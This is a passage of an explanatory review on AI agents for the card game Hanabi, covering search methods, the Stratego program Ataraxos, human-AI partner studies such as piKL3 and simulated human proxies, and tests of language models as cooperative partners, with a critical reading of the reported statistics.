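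With five-card hands, the learned version gets about 90% of the benefit of exact search in less than a quarter of the time. With six-card hands, it gets 76% of the benefit and runs 42 times as fast. Larger hands make the game easier because each hint covers more cards, so Hu and colleagues reduced the number of hint tokens in the seven-card game to leave room for improvement.

A larger blueprint, trained for 72 hours to see how high the standard game's score could go, averaged 24.42 without search, 24.66 with exact search and 24.62 with Learned Belief Search.

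### Why longer rollouts did worse

With the standard blueprint, the average score rises from 24.26 for one-move rollouts to 24.48 for 16-move rollouts, then falls to 24.45 for 32 moves and 24.42 for rollouts to the end of the game. Sixteen moves was also the best length for the three other blueprints that Hu and colleagues tried.

They suspect that full-length rollouts lead the agents into positions that were rare in training, where the belief network is less accurate. Shorter rollouts may steer the agents away from these positions, because the blueprint tends to give such positions low values. As evidence, they report that the belief network failed completely, forcing a return to the blueprint, in 0.1% of games with full-length rollouts but only 0.0083% with shorter ones.

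These failures are too rare to cause the difference directly. Even if every failure lost all 25 points, the average would fall by only 0.025, less than half of the 0.06-point gap. The failures could still indicate milder errors in many more games. Noise may also contribute, since a longer rollout includes more random card draws.

The explanation suggests a general drawback of learned beliefs. Search helps partly by finding good moves that the blueprint rarely played, but those moves lead to positions that were least common in the belief network's training data. Hu and colleagues propose retraining the network on games played with search.

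The network has the same problem when both players search, because it learned only from games in which everyone followed the blueprint. In that test, the average score dropped from 24.48 when one player searched to 24.34 when both did.

### Departing from the blueprint together

Even joint SPARTA evaluates only one move at a time and assumes that everyone follows the blueprint afterward, so it can't find a pair of moves that works only if both players deviate, such as a new kind of hint and the right response to it. Checking every joint plan for two moves would mean comparing about 20²⁰ possibilities.

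In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) train a copy of the blueprint network further at each decision instead of listing the plans. The training uses games simulated from the current position. If the new policy scores sufficiently better than the blueprint in test rollouts, the players use it for the next move or moves. In the joint version, the simulations start from the public belief, so each player could in principle run the same training. For convenience, the researchers ran it once and shared the result.

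In standard Hanabi, this joint version averaged 24.62 and joint SPARTA with the same blueprint averaged 24.61, which is no real difference. In a harder game with two hint tokens, it averaged 23.76 against 23.67 and scored perfectly in 31.0% of games against 26.9%. The difference in average score is less than two standard errors, but the difference in perfect games is almost three standard errors, so planning joint deviations probably helps when hints are scarce. The joint version took about 180 seconds per move.

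Another approach is to let both players search but keep them close to the blueprint, so that beliefs based on it stay roughly correct. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, treat search as one more step of a learning algorithm, applied only to the current decision. Their mirror descent search estimates each action's value Q(a) from rollouts and updates the blueprint π as follows:

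π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(ηQ(a)).

The step size η controls how far the new policy can move from the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint gives a hint 90% of the time and discards 10% of the time, and η is 10. If the discard scores 0.1 points higher than the hint in rollouts, the hint's probability falls to about 77%. If the discard scores 0.3 points higher, its own probability rises to about 69%. In Hanabi, the program plays the action with the highest probability after the update, so it would hint in the first case and discard in the second. SPARTA would discard in both cases, because both gains exceed 0.05.

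Sokota and colleagues prove that if every player makes this update at every decision, the team's expected score can't fall, provided the action values are exact, the blueprint gives every action some probability and the step size is small enough. In the seven-card game, they found that very small steps gained little and steps that were too large could hurt performance.

With a learned belief and both players searching, the method averaged 24.62 in the standard game and took about two seconds per move. One-player SPARTA with the same blueprint and belief network averaged 24.52. Having a second player search was an advantage here, although it had made Learned Belief Search worse.

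Belief fine-tuning, which Sokota and co-authors introduced in 2022, retrains the belief network during play so that it follows the search policy instead of the blueprint. In seven-card Hanabi, adding it to one-player policy fine-tuning changed the average score from 24.14 to 24.18, a difference within the margin of error, and nearly tripled the time per move. Mirror descent search averaged 24.28 without belief fine-tuning.

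### The best two-player score

The same approach led to Ataraxos. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

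A 2026 revision of the paper, under a new title, added Hanabi. Sokota and colleagues trained each Hanabi policy on one graphics processor for two days and each belief network for one day. During play, every player runs 10,000 rollouts per decision, using hands drawn from the belief network, then makes one cautious policy update.

| Two-player method | Searchers | Belief | Average | Perfect games |
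|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint SPARTA with SAD | both | exact | 24.61 ± 0.01 | 75.5% |
| Joint policy fine-tuning | both | exact | 24.62 ± 0.03 | 75.9% |
| Mirror descent search | both | learned | 24.62 ± 0.02 | not reported |
| One-player SPARTA, larger blueprint | one | exact | 24.66 ± 0.01 | not reported |
| Ataraxos | both | learned | 24.654 ± 0.007 | 77.5% |

Sokota and colleagues call the Ataraxos result a new record, but they compare it with the 24.62 from policy fine-tuning. Ataraxos is about level with the 24.66 that Hu and colleagues had already reported in 2021, so the two methods share the best two-player self-play score. Ataraxos does have the highest reported share of perfect games. Some shuffles make a perfect score impossible, and the highest achievable average is unknown.

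Ataraxos averaged 24.86 with three players, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five. The hand-coded program WTFWThat, with one player searching, had already reached 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five, so Ataraxos holds the four- and five-player records only among learned policies.

General-purpose language models were well behind these specialized agents in early 2026. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared the self-play scores of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, with the scores from 80,699 games between people. The best models reached about the 25th percentile. Much stronger models have come out since, so those results are probably out of date.

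## Do these methods produce good partners for people?

The records in the last section all come from self-play, where every player has learned the same code. An outsider may be unable to guess this code, because much of it is arbitrary. In BAD's color code, for example, hinting "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play their newest card, while hinting "white" or "blue" sometimes led to a discard. The rules treat all five colors alike, so another training run could just as easily reverse the two pairs. If agents from the two runs played together, one would signal a play and the other might discard the card. Self-play training doesn't penalize these arbitrary choices, because every player makes the same ones.

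People's conventions can also fail with AI partners. Fukushima and colleagues studied cards that people played even though no hint had pointed to them. Based on literal information alone, 68.5% of these plays should have failed in games between people, but only 22.3% did. With rule-based AI partners, 72.2% should have failed and 84.3% did. The two groups of players differed, but people were probably reading meaning into AI moves that had none.

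Some methods try to avoid arbitrary conventions without using human data. Other-Play, which Hu, Foerster and two colleagues introduced in 2020, requires an agent to treat interchangeable colors alike, so it can't give one of them a special meaning. Off-belief learning starts with an agent that interprets past moves as if the players had chosen them at random. Each later agent interprets moves as if the previous agent had made them, so separate training runs tend to produce similar conventions.

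### Keeping search close to human play

Another approach is to learn people's conventions from records of their games. Behavioral cloning does this, but a clone also copies people's mistakes. Search corrects mistakes, but it may also abandon the conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the two in a method called piKL, which penalizes search for departing from an anchor policy. In Hanabi, the anchor is the clone. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the new policy π maximizes

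Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_anchor(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from the anchor, and λ sets the price of departing. The solution is

P(a) ∝ π_anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

This is the same formula as the mirror descent update in the previous section, with 1/λ as the step size, except that piKL starts from a policy learned from people.

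Suppose the anchor gives a hint a probability of 0.6 and a discard a probability of 0.1, while rollouts estimate 20 points for the hint and 21 for the discard. The hint's new probability divided by the discard's is 6 × exp(−1/λ). This ratio is about 3.6 at λ = 2, which makes the hint more likely, and about 0.8 at λ = 0.5, which makes the discard more likely. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.56. If the hint were worth 10 points less than the discard, the discard would be far more likely at either setting. With a suitable λ, the agent therefore keeps human habits that lose few points and avoids serious mistakes.

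Jacob and colleagues tested this in Hanabi by measuring how often each policy's top choice matched a person's move in 4,000 recorded games. They also measured self-play scores. The scores below are for teams whose players always take their top choice. Both players search in every row except the first.

| Policy | Human moves predicted | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 |
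| piKL, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| piKL, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 19.98 |

At λ = 10, piKL predicted human moves at least as well as the clone and still scored 21.98. Most of the improvement came from avoiding blunders, especially ones that lost the last life, while the signals stayed much the same.

The penalty also made it safer for both players to search. Adding a second searcher lowered the score from 22.78 to 19.98 without the penalty, but raised it from 23.07 to 23.72 with the penalty at λ = 0.5.

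### The three steps of piKL3

The piKL3 method applies the same idea three times: to model people, to train a partner for them, and to choose moves during play.

For the first step, Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, without removing weak players. The teams in the training games averaged 15.88 points, and the clone averaged 19.72 in self-play. It scored higher than the people it imitated because it always played the move it predicted was most likely, which filtered out many occasional errors. When Jacob and colleagues instead sampled such a clone's moves from its predicted probabilities, it averaged only 8.81.

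One clone can't represent both beginners and strong players. Hu and colleagues therefore simulated 250,000 games in which each player used piKL search with its own λ, a value near 1, 2, 5 or 10. They always used the original clone as the anchor, to keep the simulated players from drifting away from human conventions. The simulations took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the approximate λ as an extra input that works like a skill setting. The resulting human model's average self-play score is 21.81 at the setting closest to the clone and 22.66 at the strongest.

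The second step trains a best response to this human model. Ordinary training can exploit quirks of the partner network. For example, an odd hint might happen to make the network play slightly better but confuse a person. To discourage this, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log π_clone(a),

with λ = 0.1. If people choose one action a tenth as often as another, it must be worth at least 0.23 points more for the agent to prefer it. The penalty therefore mostly settles close calls. The agent averages between 22.99 and 23.34 with the human model, depending on the model's skill setting.

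In the third step, the agent uses Learned Belief Search during play, with the best response as the anchor and λ = 2. If the anchor gives one action a tenth of the probability of another, the less likely action now has to be worth 4.6 points more to be chosen, so search mainly changes the agent's move to prevent serious mistakes. The agent is most likely to make these when a person does something that was rare in training. The learned belief matters here because people don't follow the human model exactly, so their moves could quickly rule out every hand on SPARTA's list of possible hands.

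### Two experiments with people

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response, which was trained with the original clone as its partner and without a penalty or search. They recruited 56 testers through social media, Hanabi communities and advertisements. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert who had played for over 500 hours. The order was random, players couldn't chat, and random usernames and artificial delays helped hide which partners were AI. A lost game scored zero. The table gives average scores and standard errors by the testers' self-described skill.

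| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

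Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 plays better than human experts with a varied group of strangers. Its average score was 2.64 points higher than the experts'. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.47² + 1.28²), or about 1.95 points. The lead would then be about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The averages aren't independent, though, because the same testers played with every partner. If testers who did well with one partner also tended to do well with another, comparing each tester's own scores would give a more precise result, but Hu and colleagues don't report that comparison. For the lead to be significant at the 5% level, the correlation between a tester's scores with the two partners would have to be at least about 0.53. Differences between the four skill groups produce a correlation of only about 0.12,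 so most of the required correlation would have to come from differences between testers in the same group. The published figures therefore don't establish the claim, though it may be true.

The evidence is better for ordinary players. The 40 beginners and intermediate players averaged 16.8 with piKL3 and 12.3 with human experts, a gap of about two standard errors. However, this grouping was chosen after the results were known. These players did just as well with the plain best response, averaging 17.5, so learning from ordinary players' games may have been enough to produce a good partner for them, without the additions in piKL3.

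piKL3's overall lead over the plain best response amounts to just 25 points across all 56 games, and 20 of those come from one newcomer's game. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference isn't significant. Expert testers did best with human experts, who often know the same published conventions. Few of those experts play on BoardGameArena, so the agents had little chance to learn from them.

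The second experiment compared the two agents by having experts alternate between them for up to 20 games. The players knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| Experts playing with | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.52% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.86% |

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call both results strongly suggestive. These values match one-sided tests that treat every game as independent. Two-sided tests would double them, and the games weren't fully independent because each expert could play many. piKL3 is probably the better partner for experts, but this experiment leaves considerable doubt.

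Hu and colleagues couldn't run enough games to separately test the better human model, the penalty in training and the search during play, so it is unclear which of the three produced any advantage. They also didn't test Other-Play or off-belief learning with these players.

### A test with simulated people

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper test that other researchers can repeat. The team, which includes Foerster, built simulated human partners, called proxies, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They first trained clones to imitate the human players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The two clones for two-player games lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of self-play games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies matched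 63% of human moves, three and eight percentage points below the clones they came from.

Entrants to the challenge can train on 3,079 open games, 1,858 of them for two players. They then get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on a private server so that nobody can train against them. The table shows some of the two-player baseline scores, with lost games scored as zero.

| Agent | Human games available | Average with proxies |
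|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | full private collection | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | open games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | open games | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Clone | open games | 2.12 |

With plenty of human data, a plain best response scores almost as well with the proxies as the proxies do in self-play (22.76 on average), but it has the advantage of having learned from the same games as they did. With only the open games, it does worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data. Penalized self-play also does poorly when the clone it starts from is weak. This matters for piKL3, which relied on a very large dataset and isn't among the baselines.

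All the games used to build the proxies follow a published family of conventions, and the open two-player games average 23.37 points, compared with 15.88 in piKL3's training data. A good score with the proxies is therefore weak evidence that an agent would play well with beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues also hadn't tested the proxies in games with people, which they describe as the ultimate check.

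### Which partners people prefer

People don't necessarily prefer the partner they score highest with. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, asked 241 people to play four games with one agent and four with another. The study tested eight agents, including one that moved at random. Participants rated each agent they played with on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and the researchers combined these ratings into a 35-point teamwork score.

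Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. This showed that learned agents could do better than they had in an earlier study by Siu and others, where people preferred rule-based agents. The Other-Play agent had the highest average score with unfamiliar AI partners, but people rated it about the same as the hand-coded SmartBot.

Without the random agent, the teamwork rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the score that the person and agent achieved together. Its correlation with the agent's average score with unrelated AI partners was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Its correlation with the variety of the agent's actions was higher, at 0.30, but fell to −0.09 when the random agent was included. These measures have one value per agent, and only seven agents remain without the random one, so the correlations could easily change with a different selection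 of agents.

The evidence that people dislike obvious mistakes is more direct. Participants could press a button when they found their partner's last move questionable. Of the presses that came after an agent played a card, 43% were for cards the agent had enough information to know were unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that the rating is 9 points lower for each additional percentage point of moves that discard a card known to be playable. However, none of the seven nonrandom agents made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extends beyond the data.

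Siu and colleagues left out piKL3 because its model wasn't public. The two human experiments with piKL3 measured only scores, so they don't show whether people enjoyed playing with it or trusted it.

### Language models as partners

A language model can read descriptions of human conventions instead of learning them from recorded moves. In 2025, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best model averaged more than 15 points when given strategy advice and a list of each card's possible identities. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so their scores aren't comparable with piKL3's.

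*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the fuller account of these tests, also covers mixed teams. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of the stronger Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the average by about 1.7 points, so unfamiliar partners didn't cause the sharp drop common among agents trained by self-play. However, this was only one pair of models, and neither had a highly efficient private code that a new partner could fail to understand.

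Human conventions were harder for the models to use. In the tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 with the two-player human proxies. Adding a description of the proxies' conventions to its prompt raised this to 9.91, but the median stayed at zero, so at least half the games still ended in a loss. With three players, it averaged 14.62, the highest of any baseline without access to the full private collection. Each of these figures comes from only 100 games. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) found that shared conventions mattered more for language-model teams than any change to a single agent.

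Newer models still have trouble recognizing when they don't share a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests them in a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can signal without losing points by switching on a light, and Bob then earns 10 points for a correct guess or loses 10 for a wrong one. She can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. The light could equally mean either animal, so strangers should choose the guaranteed 5.

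In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the choice between using the light to mean "cat" or "dog" was arbitrary, but still used it to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 decided that "dog" was the natural meaning. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it chose the safer option of showing Bob the animal about 5% of the time instead of 75%. Conflicting assumptions about what a signal means also caused most failures in a small version of Hanabi. Often, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card should be played, but the player giving it did not share that assumption.

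More capable models weren't consistently better at this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also gave both players a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. With it, the models they tested consistently chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game, but they also kept choosing it in games where they had time to develop a convention together. Hayler and colleagues say off-belief learning would have a similar problem because it ignores conventions that partners develop as they play.
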